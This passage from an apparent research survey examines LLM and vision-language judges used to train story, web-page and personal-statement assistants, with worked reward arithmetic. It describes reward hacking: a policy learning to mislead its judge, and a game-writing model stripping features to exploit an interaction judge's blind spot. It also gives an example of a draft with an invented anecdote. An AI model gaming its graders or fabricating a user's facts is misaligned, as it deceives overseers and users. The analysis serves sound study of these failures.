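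A judge may reward misleading text even when it compares each answer directly with a good reference, as *R2-Write* (2026) does in its reward. Arena-Hard also compares the policy's answer with a competent one, and GPT-4.1 still preferred the misleading text.

Early stopping works well when a second judge can detect the problem. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) scores the policy's answers to unfamiliar requests every 20 steps with both the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family. A judge that always scores one point too high shifts its whole curve up without widening the gap between the curves, so a widening gap is a sign of reward hacking. This comparison would have caught the collapse under the direct judges, and the developer could have kept the version of the policy from the peak.

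With the reasoning judges, both scores rose together and no such gap appeared. Choosing the checkpoint that gpt-oss-120b scored highest would have selected a policy that had learned to mislead it. A penalty for drifting from the starting model wouldn't necessarily help either. Liu and colleagues tried four strengths with a direct judge, and none prevented reward hacking.

Both gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1 come from OpenAI, so a judge from another developer might have detected this. Rajendhran and colleagues ran such a check by having Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 compare stories by five models. It ranked their POLARIS model second, as Gemini 3 Flash had. Readers also preferred the trained model to the untrained one. Together, these results make it unlikely that the POLARIS model succeeds mainly by exploiting flaws in its judge.

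The short training run may also have protected the POLARIS model. It wrote about 6,400 drafts (8 groups of five at each of 160 steps), while a full run by Liu and colleagues produced about 190 times as many answers. The POLARIS model's scores were still rising when training ended, and Rajendhran and colleagues suggest that more training would help. It might, but the misleading Llama policy also improved slowly for hundreds of steps before its scores rose sharply, so people would need to keep reading the stories during a longer run.

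## Web pages graded by vision-language models and by designers

Unlike a story, a web page has to be rendered in a browser before a judge can grade it. ColBench's grader uses CLIP similarity to compare a screenshot of the page with a hidden design. Several newer systems have no hidden design. They show screenshots to a vision-language model, which reads images as well as text, and train on its assessments. Like the POLARIS story writer, these systems work from one written request and have no client to consult.

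### Three screenshots and a zero

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ReLook*, trained two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, on a collection of 3,000 web tasks. A program opens each page and takes three screenshots about a second apart, so that the judge can tell whether anything moves. The judge, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, receives the screenshots together with the request and the code. It scores how well the page follows the request, how well the layout, fonts and colours work, and whether any interactive parts seem to be in order. The reward is

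reward = visual score × length factor

The length factor is 1 for output of up to 12,000 tokens and falls steadily to 0 at 14,000. If any of the three screenshots is invalid, for example because the page fails to load, the visual score is 0. Without this rule, the judge, which also reads the code, might give a good score to tidy code for a page that never appears.

The share of pages that rendered properly rose from about 40% at the start of training to about 80% at the end. The zero score probably caused much of this rise. Li and colleagues credit an instruction in the prompt to write code that a browser can run, but the prompt included that instruction from the beginning, so it can't easily explain a rise during training.

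The judge also writes comments on each page, and the model uses them to revise the page. Some revisions scored worse than the version they replaced. Li and colleagues first penalized these revisions, but the model learned to avoid the penalty by revising less often. They then dropped the penalty and kept a revision only if it beat the best score so far, with up to ten attempts in each round.

Under that rule, the program can accept a page that scored higher only by luck. Suppose every new version is exactly as good as the current one, and the judge's scores differ only by chance. With ten attempts there are eleven scores, and the current version has the highest only one time in eleven, so the program would accept a new page 91% of the time. Real revisions do differ in quality, but it would be sensible to score each accepted page a second time.

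To check the result, Li and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had no part in the training, to score pages for 300 test tasks. The untrained Qwen model averaged 21.6 out of 100. Training on the visual score raised the average to 24.9, adding the rule about pages that fail to render raised it to 25.8, and adding the rule about revisions raised it to 27.9. GPT-4o averaged 33.3. Five people also tried out pages by the trained and untrained models for 100 tasks, without knowing which was which. The majority preferred the trained model's page in 50 cases and the untrained model's in 20, and saw no difference in 30. This is good evidence that the whole procedure improved the pages, but the comparison can't separate the effect of the judge's scores from that of the revisions.

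### Cheap checks first

Running a large vision-language model on a page that doesn't load is a waste of money. Jiang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *WebGen-R1*, arranged their grader to avoid this. They trained a model with 7 billion parameters to write websites of several pages, starting from a template that already contains the parts most likely to break, such as the build settings. The grader works in stages:

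- A program checks that the required files and commands are present and follow the right format. If they don't, the reward is 0.
- The program installs and builds the site, opens it in a browser and takes screenshots. If the build fails, the reward is 0.
- A vision-language model scores the screenshots from 0 to 5. The site gets a bonus if it runs without error messages, and another if the model wrote out its reasoning in the required format.

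The share of sites that rendered properly rose from 30.6% to 95.9%.

The zeros also change what the model learns early in training. Suppose four attempts at a bakery's site score 0, 0, 0 and 3. The average is 0.75 and the sample standard deviation is 1.5, so the working site has an advantage of +1.5, and it would have the same advantage if it scored 5. When only one attempt in a group renders, its visual score makes no difference, and GRPO reinforces it just for working. If each attempt has a 31% chance of rendering, only about 36% of groups of four contain two or more working sites. The judge's visual scores therefore have little influence at first and much more once nearly every site renders.

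A site that renders may still not work. Jiang and colleagues' measure of functional quality rose from 1.6% to only 29.2%, far below the share of sites that rendered. The reward does little to correct this, because a button that does nothing usually produces no error message and looks fine in a screenshot. Jiang and colleagues considered having a software agent click through every site, but decided that this would cost too much and that the agent's mistakes would make the scores unreliable.

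### A judge that clicks, and the plainer pages it rewarded

By November 2026, another team had built such a grader. In *Catalyzing Interactive HTML Generation Capabilities via High-Fidelity Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a method they call WebCatalyst to train Qwen3.6-35B-A3B to write small browser games. GPT-5.6 Terra, an OpenAI model, plays each game for up to eight actions, such as clicking a button or holding down a key. It compares the screenshots before and after each action and writes an assessment, then combines these assessments into a score from 0 to 100.

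Training on this score alone raised the model's function score from 56.1 to 60.5 on Cookie-Bench Mini Games, a benchmark of 156 requests, but lowered its looks score from 81.5 to 71.3. The model had learned to simplify the design and leave out features, keeping a few interactions that the judge could easily verify.

Wang and colleagues explain this as a blind spot in the judge, which overlooks a decline in appearance when a page works better. The scoring formula probably contributed too. The look of the screenshots counts for 15% of the total and the reliability of the interactions for 20%, so a page that loses 20 points for looks loses 3 points overall, and 15 more points for reliability make up for that. The judge can also cap the total. A game whose central mechanic is blocked can't score above 60, while gaps in polish lower the cap only to 90. Under these rules, a plain page that always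 works can score high even if the judge notices how plain it is.

The remedy is a comparison with a reference screenshot. Before training, GPT-5.5 builds a page for each request, and the same grader plays it. The program picks the best-scoring screenshot from the reference page and the best from the new page. A judge then estimates how much worse the new page looks in layout, visual hierarchy and completeness, on a scale from 0 to 100. The reward becomes

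reward = (interaction score − visual loss) / 100

The visual loss is 0 if the new page looks about as good as the reference or better. Suppose one draft of the bakery's site is very plain and gets an interaction score of 78, while a fuller draft gets 72 because one of its menus is awkward. The plain draft would win on that score alone. But if it loses 15 points in the visual comparison and the fuller draft loses none, the rewards are 0.63 and 0.72, and the fuller draft wins.

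This use of a reference differs from ColBench's. A page can look nothing like GPT-5.5's version and lose no points if the judge considers it equally good. The reference is also just another model's answer to the request, so it contains no private information about what the client wants.

| Training | Looks | Function | Average of the two | Accuracy on ordinary web pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.5 | 56.1 | 68.8 | 48.8 |
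| Interaction score alone | 71.3 | 60.5 | 65.9 | 52.2 |
| With the model's own earlier pages as references | 82.7 | 57.3 | 70.0 | 55.5 |
| With GPT-5.5's pages as references | 82.3 | 58.2 | 70.3 | 56.8 |
| GPT-5.5 references plus credit for code that worked | 87.5 | 63.2 | 75.3 | 56.9 |

The comparison restored the games' looks, even when the references were the model's own pages from before training. Those weaker references became less effective later in training, when several scores declined again, whereas GPT-5.5's pages kept the results fairly stable. However, adding the comparison erased about half of the gain in the games' function. The version in the bottom row recovered that loss by recording which parts of the code ran during successful actions and giving them more of the credit. It is less clear why this also improved looks by 5 points. Wang and colleagues list a single random seed,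 so chance may account for some of the differences in the table.

A developer could have missed the problem because accuracy on ordinary web pages (right-hand column) rose by 3.4 points during the same training that lowered the games' scores for looks. The benchmark for ordinary pages mostly tests whether specific operations work, so it gave little sign that the model was simplifying its designs. However, the scores for looks come from language models, and Wang and colleagues did not ask people whether the simplified games looked worse.

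They did compare several judges with people. Team members used more than 70 pages by seven or eight models and rated them without knowing which model had made each one. GPT-5.6 Terra's scores after playing them correlated at 0.81 with these ratings, compared with 0.31 for a judge that received the code, screenshots and a rubric but couldn't interact with the page. The comparison favored the interaction judge because the raters used a simplified version of its criteria, and games depend on interaction far more than a bakery's home page does. Even so, the gap suggests that judges like those in ReLook and WebGen-R1 miss much of what matters on interactive pages.

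A correlation of 0.81 also didn't prevent the loophole. As with the misleading Llama policy, agreement on existing models' output didn't predict what training would produce.

Grading by interaction is now fairly affordable, but it is slow. Playing and assessing one page cost about 34 cents, or roughly $1,075 for the 3,200 pages in the training run, and each batch of 80 pages took about 40 minutes.

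### Do judges agree with designers?

People who run a web page can agree more easily on whether it works than on whether it looks good. In *AUV-BENCH*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 1,395 working web pages and had professional designers rate them from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, including colour, typography and layout. Three designers rated each page, and the average of their ratings served as the correct answer. Deng and colleagues removed seven designers who had given every page the same extreme score, which left 44.

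They then tested 12 models. The seven strongest had rank correlations with the designers' averages of 0.50 to 0.57, which Deng and colleagues describe as moderate agreement. That sounds unimpressive until one compares it with how well the designers agree. By Deng and colleagues' reliability figures, two individual designers' ratings correlate at about 0.37. The averages of two separate groups of three would correlate at about 0.64. From these one can estimate how well a single designer would match the average of three others:

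√(0.37 × 0.64) ≈ 0.49

By this estimate, the best models match the designers' average about as well as another designer would. The comparison is rough because some designers rate everything more harshly than others, which lowers the figures for designers but doesn't affect a single model's rank correlation.

The models were more lenient than the designers. GPT-5.4, which Deng and colleagues tested separately for use as a judge, rated pages 0.81 points too high on average. A constant excess cancels out in GRPO training, but it matters when measuring how good the pages are. Deng and colleagues corrected for it when they scored pages that the models had built themselves. Kimi-K3 won 79.5% of its comparisons with other models, but its pages averaged only 3.18 out of 5.

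### Finding the fault

A judge can grade pages well overall without knowing what is wrong with them. To test whether models could identify specific faults, Deng and colleagues added faults, such as errors in typography, spacing or colour, to 660 pages. Each model saw the original and damaged versions of a page and had to identify the damaged one, name every type of fault and mark where each fault was.

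Claude Opus 5, the best performer, identified the damaged page about 91% of the time but got the whole diagnosis right in only 24.7% of cases. A diagnosis counted as wrong if it missed one region or included an extra one. The share of fully correct diagnoses fell from 37% for pages with one fault to 14% for pages with two or three and 2% for pages with four to six.

In a test more directly relevant to training, Deng and colleagues asked two models to score the original and damaged pages separately. Qwen3.7-Plus gave both versions the same overall score in 83.5% of cases, and Qwen3.8-Max did so in 86.4%. But when Qwen3.8-Max received both versions together, it identified the damaged one about 80% of the time. The model could evidently detect the damage, but it was usually too small to change the score on a five-point scale.

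Most judges used in training score each page separately. If they behave like these two models, pages with and without a spacing fault will often get the same score, and GRPO won't favour the better one. Showing the judge two pages at once should help, which fits the success of the ranking-based reward in *UI2Code^N*.

Wrong diagnoses can also do harm when a model acts on them. Deng and colleagues had models repair the damaged pages with and without their own diagnoses. For Kimi-K3, a diagnosis that named the right types of fault raised the success rate by 17.2 percentage points, and an incorrect one lowered it by 17.5. This may partly explain why some of ReLook's revisions got worse after the judge commented on them.

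### Judging advice instead of looks

In *Automatic multimodal UX improvement recommendations from LLM agent user simulations*, Chowdhury, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked judges a narrower question, whether each recommendation for improving a website would be useful to a customer with a particular background and task. A language model played the customer, such as a young professional looking for cotton trousers on sale, and used a real shopping or banking site. Another step then turned its experience into the recommendations.

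Three people each did the judge's task for 43 recommendations. GPT-5.4 was too generous at first, and its kappa (agreement corrected for chance) with the majority of the three was 0.40. Adding one sentence that asked it to be more conservative raised this to 0.48. GPT-5.5 reached 0.591. The three people's kappa with one another was 0.724, which Chowdhury and colleagues treat as the practical ceiling for a judge.

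That ceiling is probably too high. The three people's agreement was only 0.38 when they worked independently, and it rose to 0.72 after they debated the cases and changed some answers. The judges took no part in the debate. The three people were also doctoral students with experience in engineering teams, not professional designers. With 43 recommendations, each judge's kappa has a margin of error of roughly 0.25 either way, so even the difference between GPT-5.5 and the human figure could be due to chance.

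The annotators struggled most with medium-priority recommendations, where they weren't sure how useful a change had to be. Discussing this resolved much of their disagreement, so some apparent differences in taste may be differences in how people understand the question.

### Twenty designers and the same 600 pairs

Some disagreement comes from taste. For *DesignPref*, Peng, Bigham and Wu (2025) had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro design screens for mobile apps. Twenty professional designers each compared the same 600 pairs of screens, giving 12,000 judgements. On average, two designers chose the same screen in 62.4% of pairs, and Krippendorff's alpha was 0.25, where 1 is perfect agreement.

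Agreement depended on the kind of screen. It was highest for forms, at 72%, and only 54% to 57% for login pages, camera screens and media players. Peng and colleagues asked 13 of the designers to explain their choices on pairs that had divided the group almost evenly, and used GPT-5 to sort the explanations. Four differences kept coming up:

- Some designers liked a calm screen with few options, and others wanted more information in one view.
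- Some found light, neutral colours trustworthy, and others found dark or saturated colours more expressive.
- Some liked large photographs and decoration, and others thought they distracted from the task.
- Some wanted one prominent button, and others wanted more of the app's features in view.

None of these is a mistake that better training would correct.

In support of ReLook, Li and colleagues cite an earlier benchmark in which vision-language judges agreed with expert web developers more than 90% of the time. That figure contrasts sharply with the results of Deng and colleagues and of Peng and colleagues. The benchmark's experts assessed whether pages matched the request, had a correct layout and responded properly. Peng and colleagues' designers chose between screens made by two strong models, and often both screens were acceptable. A judge can therefore be reliable at assessing whether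 a page is correct but poor at predicting which of two good pages a particular person would prefer.

### One model for everyone or one for each designer

Peng and colleagues then tested whether a grader could learn an individual's taste. They started with UIClip, a version of CLIP that other researchers had adapted to score interface designs. They trained one copy per designer, each on 360 choices by that designer, and one shared copy on all 20 designers' choices. They also gave GPT-5 eight similar past comparisons as examples, taken either from the individual designer or from the whole group.

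| Grader | Agreement with individual designers |
|---|---|
| UIClip, one copy per designer | 60.2% |
| UIClip, shared copy with all the data | 57.5% |
| UIClip, shared copy with one-twentieth of the data | 56.7% |
| GPT-5 with the designer's own choices as examples | 58.9% |
| GPT-5 with the group's choices as examples | 57.6% |
| GPT-5 with no examples | 57.7% |

The personal copies beat the shared copy even though the shared copy had 20 times as much data, so matching a copy to one designer's taste helped more than giving it more choices. The advantage is small, and each figure, based on 2,400 judgements, has a margin of error of about 2 points. The shared copy was better at predicting how strong a preference was, with 41.2% accuracy against 34.4%. Each designer also had to spend about 90 minutes making 600 comparisons, which few clients would do before ordering a web page.

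Disagreement among designers doesn't explain all of these low figures. By the ceiling formula used for story judges, a grader that gives everyone the same answer could agree with individual designers in at most about 75% of cases. The shared copy reached only 57.5%, well below that ceiling, so it probably misses much of what designers have in common as well as what separates them.

### Rankings, comments, sketches and edits

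If choosing between two screens produces such noisy data, designers might teach a model more with another kind of feedback. Wu, Swearngin and colleagues (2025), in *Improving User Interface Generation Models from Designer Feedback*, tested this with 21 designers at Apple. Each designer spent about ten minutes on each of four kinds of feedback: choosing the better of two pages, writing comments, marking a screenshot with boxes and notes, and editing the page in a design program.

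Training requires pairs of pages in which one is better than the other. A designer's ranking provides such a pair. When designers wrote comments or marked up screenshots, a language model revised the page as they had suggested, and the researchers treated the revised page as better. They did the same with pages that designers edited directly. Six members of the research team then picked the better page in a sample of pairs, without knowing how the pairs were made.

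| Feedback | Pages or pairs collected | Researchers' agreement | Effect on the trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rankings | 1,063 | 49.2% | Slightly worse |
| Comments | 152 | 57.3% | Little or no improvement |
| Marked screenshots | 181 | 63.6% | Largest improvement |
| Direct edits | 64 | 76.1% | Improvement |

The researchers agreed with the designers' rankings no more often than chance. But the ranked pairs were harder to judge than the edited ones. An automatic grader had already removed the weakest pages, so a ranking usually involved two pages of similar quality, while an edit compared a page with a designer's deliberate attempt to improve it. Editing therefore produces more pairs in which one page really is better, so the 76.1% for edits doesn't show that designers share more of their taste when they edit.

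Wu and colleagues trained a separate reward model on each kind of feedback and used each one to train Qwen2.5-Coder, an open model with 32 billion parameters. Marked screenshots gave the best results, perhaps because designers could produce almost three times as many of them as edits. The reward model trained on just 181 marked screenshots also improved two other models, and the judges preferred pages by one of these, Qwen3-Coder, to pages by GPT-5.

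The same six researchers judged the trained models' pages. Although they didn't know which model had made each page, they may share tastes that outside designers don't. They made only about 27 comparisons for each pair of models, so the order of the two best kinds of feedback is uncertain. The evidence against rankings is stronger, because the model trained on them had by far the most data and came last.

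Wu and colleagues give an example of why designers' edits can be useful training data even when the designers disagree. On a checkout page where the total is hard to find, one designer might highlight it with colour and another might move it into an empty area. Both versions are better than the original, and a model can learn from both. If the designers had to choose between the two versions, their votes would conflict, and the data would no longer show that they had noticed the same fault.

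### The average of different tastes

An average score can represent the part of a judgement that designers share. In Deng and colleagues' ratings, this shared part accounted for about 37% of the variation in a single designer's scores. The rest was personal taste, differences in how designers used the scale, and chance. The shared part probably includes many of the things that make a page hard to use, such as cramped text, weak contrast or a button that visitors can't find. Designers agreed more about forms, so the shared part should also be larger for a bakery's order form than for its home page.

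When ratings depend on taste, an average can hide disagreement. If four designers each give a page 3 out of 5, it is probably an ordinary page. If another page gets two 5s and two 1s, its average is also 3, but half of the clients might love it. A judge trained to predict the average will treat the two pages as equally good.

Training can then turn a slight majority preference into a fixed style. Suppose 55% of designers prefer light pages, so a judge gives light pages 3.1 and otherwise identical dark pages 3.0. In a group with two of each, the light pages have an advantage of +0.87 and the dark ones −0.87. Because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, the advantages would be the same if every designer preferred light pages and the scores were 4 and 3. The model would learn to avoid dark pages equally strongly in both cases.

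Leaving out that division would weaken the effect, and treating near-ties as ties would remove it in this example. With either change, the assistant still wouldn't know which style a particular client prefers. For the bakery owner, the average score would be more useful for discarding pages with cramped text or hidden buttons. The assistant could then show the owner a light page and a dark one and ask which to develop.

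## What the finished artifact does not show about the user's purpose

Suppose the nurse applies for a midwifery course and asks an assistant to help with her personal statement. One draft opens with a night when she held a dying patient's hand until his daughter arrived. It is moving and well written, but the assistant made the story up. The other draft explains in plainer prose how she really did redesign her ward's handover sheet after a colleague missed a dose. The plainer draft serves her better because an interviewer may ask about the invented story, and she could lose the place for lying.

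A judge that sees only her request and the two drafts can't determine this. If the deathbed story were true, the draft that tells it might well be the better one, and its text would be exactly the same. The deciding fact is in the nurse's memory, so a more capable judge couldn't find it by reading more closely. Fit to purpose is how well the artifact does what this user needs it to do, for its real readers and occasion, and it depends partly on facts the artifact doesn't contain.

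### How a missing purpose discourages questions

The same gap affects whether an assistant learns to ask clarifying questions. Suppose the nurse requests only "a personal statement" and is equally likely to be applying for the midwifery course or for a senior post on her ward. A draft that fits her purpose is worth 0.9 to her, and one that doesn't is worth 0.4, because she can reuse parts of it. Answering a question subtracts 0.05 for her time and patience.

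If the assistant asks first, it can write the matching draft and earn 0.9 − 0.05 = 0.85. If it guesses, it earns an average of (0.9 + 0.4) / 2 = 0.65. If the judge instead doesn't know the user's purpose and gives every good draft 0.80, the reward still subtracts 0.05 for the question.

| Grader | Ask, then draft | Guess |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the purpose | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| Doesn't know the purpose | 0.75 | 0.80 |

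Training on the judge's score discourages the question, although asking would leave the nurse better off by 0.20.

Asking scores lower than guessing whenever the judge gives matching and mismatched drafts the same score, however generous or harsh that score is. A judge calibrated to how often guesses fail could lower every draft's score to 0.65, and asking would still score lower, at 0.60.

GRPO makes the effect stronger. Suppose the model asks about the user's purpose in two of four conversations and guesses it in the other two, once correctly and once wrongly. With a grader that is given the purpose, the scores are 0.85, 0.85, 0.90 and 0.40. Each conversation with a question then gets an advantage of +0.43, while the correct guess gets +0.64 and the wrong one −1.49. With a grader that isn't given the purpose, the scores are 0.75, 0.75, 0.80 and 0.80, and each conversation with a question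 gets −0.87. Asking scores only 0.05 lower than guessing here, but because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the scores, it discourages asking twice as strongly as it encourages asking with the first grader.

Some questions waste time. With these values, asking is worthwhile only if a guess would be wrong more than 10% of the time. Giving the grader the user's purpose doesn't guarantee that the assistant will ask questions. Zeng and colleagues' plain GRPO assistant wrote one draft and stopped. But without such a grader, an assistant that does ask questions will tend to stop asking them as training continues.

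### Letting the judge read the conversation

The judge could read the conversation as well as the draft. If the nurse has told the assistant that she wants the ward post, the judge can give a matching draft 0.9 and mark down one about midwifery. It also has to mark down a draft that the assistant wrote without asking, since nobody knows whether it matches. Giving such drafts 0.65 restores the full incentive to ask. If the judge is more lenient and gives them 0.80, asking still scores higher, but by 0.05 instead of 0.20.

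A transcript would also help with the invented anecdote, because the judge could flag any personal event the nurse never mentioned. In training, however, the nurse is simulated and has no past beyond her notes. If the assistant asks about something the notes leave out, she has to decline or make up an answer, and the judge would take a made-up answer as fact.

Suh and colleagues gave their judges both the conversation and the user's goal, yet real people liked the assistant trained with a prompted simulated user no better than the untrained one. The trained assistant appears to have adapted to a simulated user that was easy to work with. When it was paired with a simulated user fine-tuned on real people's messages, the same judges gave it 72.9, almost 10 points less than the assistant trained with that fine-tuned user.

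Access to the user's goal doesn't guarantee a good training signal. The choice of simulated user mattered most for writing. On a benchmark of real requests, the assistant trained with a fine-tuned simulated user met 12.9 percentage points more of the requirements in creative writing than the assistant trained with a prompted one, and 10.2 more in editing. The difference wasn't significant in mathematics and programming. The goal summaries were also too general for a judge to check whether an anecdote was true.

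*Flipping the Dialogue* (2025), which trains simulated users on real chats, notes that people typically leave a conversation without giving explicit feedback. If the nurse stops replying after the third draft, she may have copied it into her application, or she may have given up.

### How people rated 459 documents

For *SimulatorArena*, researchers at Georgia Tech and Microsoft collected ratings from the people who had asked for the documents. They paid 75 crowd workers to write emails, letters, blog posts and creative pieces with nine language models. The workers produced 459 documents of 100 to 500 words each. Much as in CollabLLM's user study, they answered planning questions beforehand and gave ratings from 1 to 10 at the end, but they had to complete only five exchanges.

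| Assistant | Interaction | Document |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 8.53 | 8.53 |
| GPT-4o | 8.45 | 8.29 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.67 | 8.20 |
| Phi-3 small | 7.45 | 7.63 |
| Phi-3 medium | 5.92 | 6.14 |

People rated the two Phi-3 models lower but hardly distinguished a small Llama model from GPT-4o, perhaps partly because GPT-4o-mini updated the document after every turn, whichever assistant the person was talking to. This could have made the prose more similar. People may also be easily pleased with a short text on a topic they chose themselves.

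The assistant and the topic together don't determine whether the user is satisfied. Among 186 pairs of people who had worked on the same topic with the same assistant, the two people in 74.2% of pairs gave their documents different ratings, and in 42.5% the ratings differed by more than one point. Each pair produced two different documents, so these figures combine differences in taste with differences in how the conversations went.

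The researchers then replaced the people with simulated users and had GPT-4o rate the results. With a detailed profile of each person, including background, preferences and writing habits, the ratings had these rank correlations with the original ones:

| Level of comparison | Interaction | Document |
|---|---|---|
| Single conversations | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| Averages for each assistant and document type | 0.70 | 0.81 |
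| Averages for each of the nine assistants | 0.37 | 0.90 |

The averages for documents agree well because each covers many conversations, so chance differences cancel out. This agreement makes the method useful for choosing between assistants. The 0.37 for interaction is less worrying than it looks, because seven of the nine assistants had average ratings between 8.45 and 8.82, so their order is partly luck. The method is also far cheaper, at about 10 cents a conversation compared with the $6.50 paid to each person.

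Training, however, scores single conversations. If ratings are roughly normally distributed, a correlation of 0.30 means that, of two conversations, the one with the higher human rating also gets the higher automatic score about 60% of the time. This figure is somewhat unfair to GPT-4o as a judge, because the simulated conversation produced a different document from the one the person rated. It is still a reason for caution about the whole procedure of simulating a particular user and scoring the result.

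GPT-4o's instructions for rating documents also omit the facts the person supplied, although the researchers had extracted those facts for the simulated user. The instructions do include the document's goal and the person's preferences about such things as tone and formality. A made-up deathbed scene that suited the nurse's preferred tone could therefore get full marks from a judge that had been given her goal. Adding her facts to the prompt would be an easy improvement.

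### Users who don't know what they want yet

So far the nurse has known her purpose but not stated it. Kim and colleagues simulated users who still have to discover what they want. *Beyond expert users* (Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin, 2026) traces the problem to missing knowledge. Its example is someone buying hiking boots who has never heard of lug depth (the depth of the tread) and so can't answer a question about it.

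Their model gives each user a target item and a list of its features, but the user starts out aware of only a few. What the assistant has to do to add a feature depends on its type, and the types come from economics:

- A search feature, such as price, needs only a question.
- An experience feature, such as style, needs examples the user can react to.
- A credence feature, such as the difference between two fabrics, needs an explanation.

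A feature's type can vary from person to person. For the nurse, the word limit might be a search feature. The tone might be an experience feature, so the assistant could show her two openings. Whether to mention a failed exam might be a credence feature, because she first needs to know how admissions tutors treat one.

To test the model, Saracay and colleagues asked 25 people about ten features of a sweater they might buy. Every participant asked for examples or an explanation at least once. They then stated a preference in 85% of cases where they had asked for examples and 75% where they had asked for an explanation. These results are good evidence that questions alone aren't always enough, but weaker evidence that the preferences were real, since any written answer counted as a preference.

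They then built a shopping benchmark with 300 simulated users, whose targets are clothes, films and books that real people had bought or rated highly. The assistant has up to five exchanges with the user, searches a catalogue and recommends five items. The user picks one based only on the features it has become aware of, and the assistant succeeds if the user picks the target.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded 94.3% of the time when it was given all of a user's preferences at the start, but 27.6% when it had to learn them through conversation. GPT-5.2 succeeded 57.0% of the time when questions could reveal every feature and 27.7% when some features needed examples or explanations. The smaller GPT-4.1-mini had the best average success rate, 36%, and also made users aware of the largest share of their preferences. GPT-5.2 often stopped talking early and put its effort into searching, and none of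 the five models typically offered explanations.

Saracay and colleagues showed how much the conversation mattered by replacing GPT-4.1-mini's descriptions of items during the chat with complete ones from the catalogue. Users became aware of 61% of their preferences instead of 44%, and the success rate rose from 36% to 46%.

These success rates are strict, because a shopper who would have been just as happy with another grey sweater counts as a failure. The results also come from shopping, where a catalogue lists every relevant feature, and nobody has such a list for a personal statement. Still, they affect whether the assistant should ask the nurse a question. If she can't answer, the assistant loses 0.05 and must guess anyway. With the earlier values, asking is worthwhile only if she can answer more than 20% of the time. Otherwise, the assistant would do better to show her something.

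Using a hidden target involves two separate assumptions. The first is that the user can see the whole target from the start, as CollabLLM's and ColBench's simulated users can. The shopping results count against this assumption. The second is that the target stays the same throughout, which Saracay and colleagues and Kim and colleagues also assume.

Some evidence suggests that users have a stable target. Kim and colleagues read all 75 conversations from their writing study and found a genuine reversal of preference in only four. But a person can settle on something during a conversation without reversing a preference. The nurse may refine the assistant's first draft and be equally pleased with the result whether that draft was a list of tips or a story. Neither conversation would contain a reversal, but they would end in different documents, and a grader with one fixed target would penalize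 one of them.

### Counting what a good result cost

A finished document also doesn't show how much work the user put into getting it. Imai, İnan and Alikhani (2026), in *From Task Success to Productive Success*, combine the two in one measure:

productivity = z(quality) − z(cost)

Here z is the number of standard deviations above or below the average for the same task. A judge with a rubric scores quality. Cost is the number of tokens the user wrote plus half the number the assistant wrote, since reading is faster than writing.

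Suppose one session gives the nurse a statement one standard deviation better than average at a cost 1.5 standard deviations above average, for a productivity of −0.5. Another gives her an average statement at a cost 0.8 standard deviations below average, for a productivity of +0.8. The quicker session scores higher, but if thirty people are competing for each place on the course, she would probably prefer the better statement. Imai and colleagues report that their main findings held under other weights, but that doesn't show which weight suits a particular user.

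The measure was applied to 184 completed sessions on three tasks from an earlier study and to 42 new sessions in which people made a chart with GPT-5.1. Sessions that produced travel plans with the highest quality rating ranged from 854 to 60,324 weighted tokens, a factor of about 70. A terminal reward based on quality alone would score those sessions equally.

Whether longer sessions gave better results depended on the task:

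| Task | Correlation between quality and cost |
|---|---|
| Summarising related research for a paper | +0.55 |
| Planning a trip | +0.27 |
| Analysing a table | −0.13 |
| Making a chart | −0.48 |

The research summaries are the closest of these to collaborative writing, and longer sessions tended to produce better ones. This is a reason to be careful with a fixed penalty per token, which CollabLLM and several later systems use. But the correlation doesn't prove that the extra conversation helped. More committed users may have written more, and a judge biased towards length would favour long sessions if they produced longer texts.

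People's own ratings mostly did not reflect how much effort a session took. Among sessions of similar quality, satisfaction was somewhat lower when the session took more effort (a correlation of −0.24). But people who made charts were more confident in the result after a session that took more effort (+0.41), perhaps because they felt more invested in it. An assistant trained on reported confidence might learn to make people work harder.

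In the same results, the judge's quality scores agreed fairly well with the researchers' own scores on the same rubric, with correlations of 0.68 and 0.74. Across 155 sessions, however, their correlation with users' ratings of their own outcomes was only 0.14. Differences in how people use rating scales may explain part of this weak correlation. Still, it suggests that a judge can apply a rubric much as an expert would, but its scores can still be a poor guide to whether the user was happy with the result.

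Imai and colleagues also compared the most and least productive quarters of sessions, and concluded that assistants should clarify early. The assistant asked probing questions in 44% of its turns in the most productive quarter and 27% in the least productive. But both groups averaged 1.81 such questions a session, and the productive sessions were about half as long. Short sessions score well by definition because the productivity measure includes cost. The share of questions in the opening part of the session, 48% against 31%, is better evidence for clarifying early, though it too is only a correlation.

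An assistant can also spare users repeated questions by remembering their answers. Mehri, Kargupta and colleagues (2026), in *MULTISESSIONCOLLAB*, gave assistants notes on a user's preferences from earlier sessions and counted how often simulated users had to correct the way the assistant helped. With Llama-3.3-70B, corrections fell from 2.98 to 1.96 a session, and success on problem-solving tasks rose from 41.8% to 46.4%. In a study with 19 people, those who worked on a mix of writing, mathematics and programming needed a median of four turns in their third session with memory and eight without. The participants were acting out assigned preferences, and some found the memory less helpful when the type of task changed. Memory can save the nurse from repeating that she likes short answers, but she will often still have to explain what a new document is for.

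### Several acceptable targets

If one hidden target is too narrow, the grader could have several and score the draft against the closest. It would then not penalize an assistant for opening the nurse's article with the curtains when her own version opens with the night shift. Chang and colleagues' work with model-written references suggests that using several makes word overlap a better measure, though only slightly better when the single reference is already good.

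The alternatives take work to produce, because a published article has only one version and somebody has to write the others from the author's notes. A language model could write them with little human effort, but the targets would then share its habits of style, and training would reward the assistant for adopting those habits.

The extra targets should differ in wording and structure but serve the same purpose. If the set includes a statement for the midwifery course and one for the ward post, any guess will match one of them. Guessing then scores 0.90 and asking 0.85, so there is no reason to ask. Even when all the targets serve the same purpose, a good draft that resembles none of them scores badly.

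### Rubrics written from the user's goals

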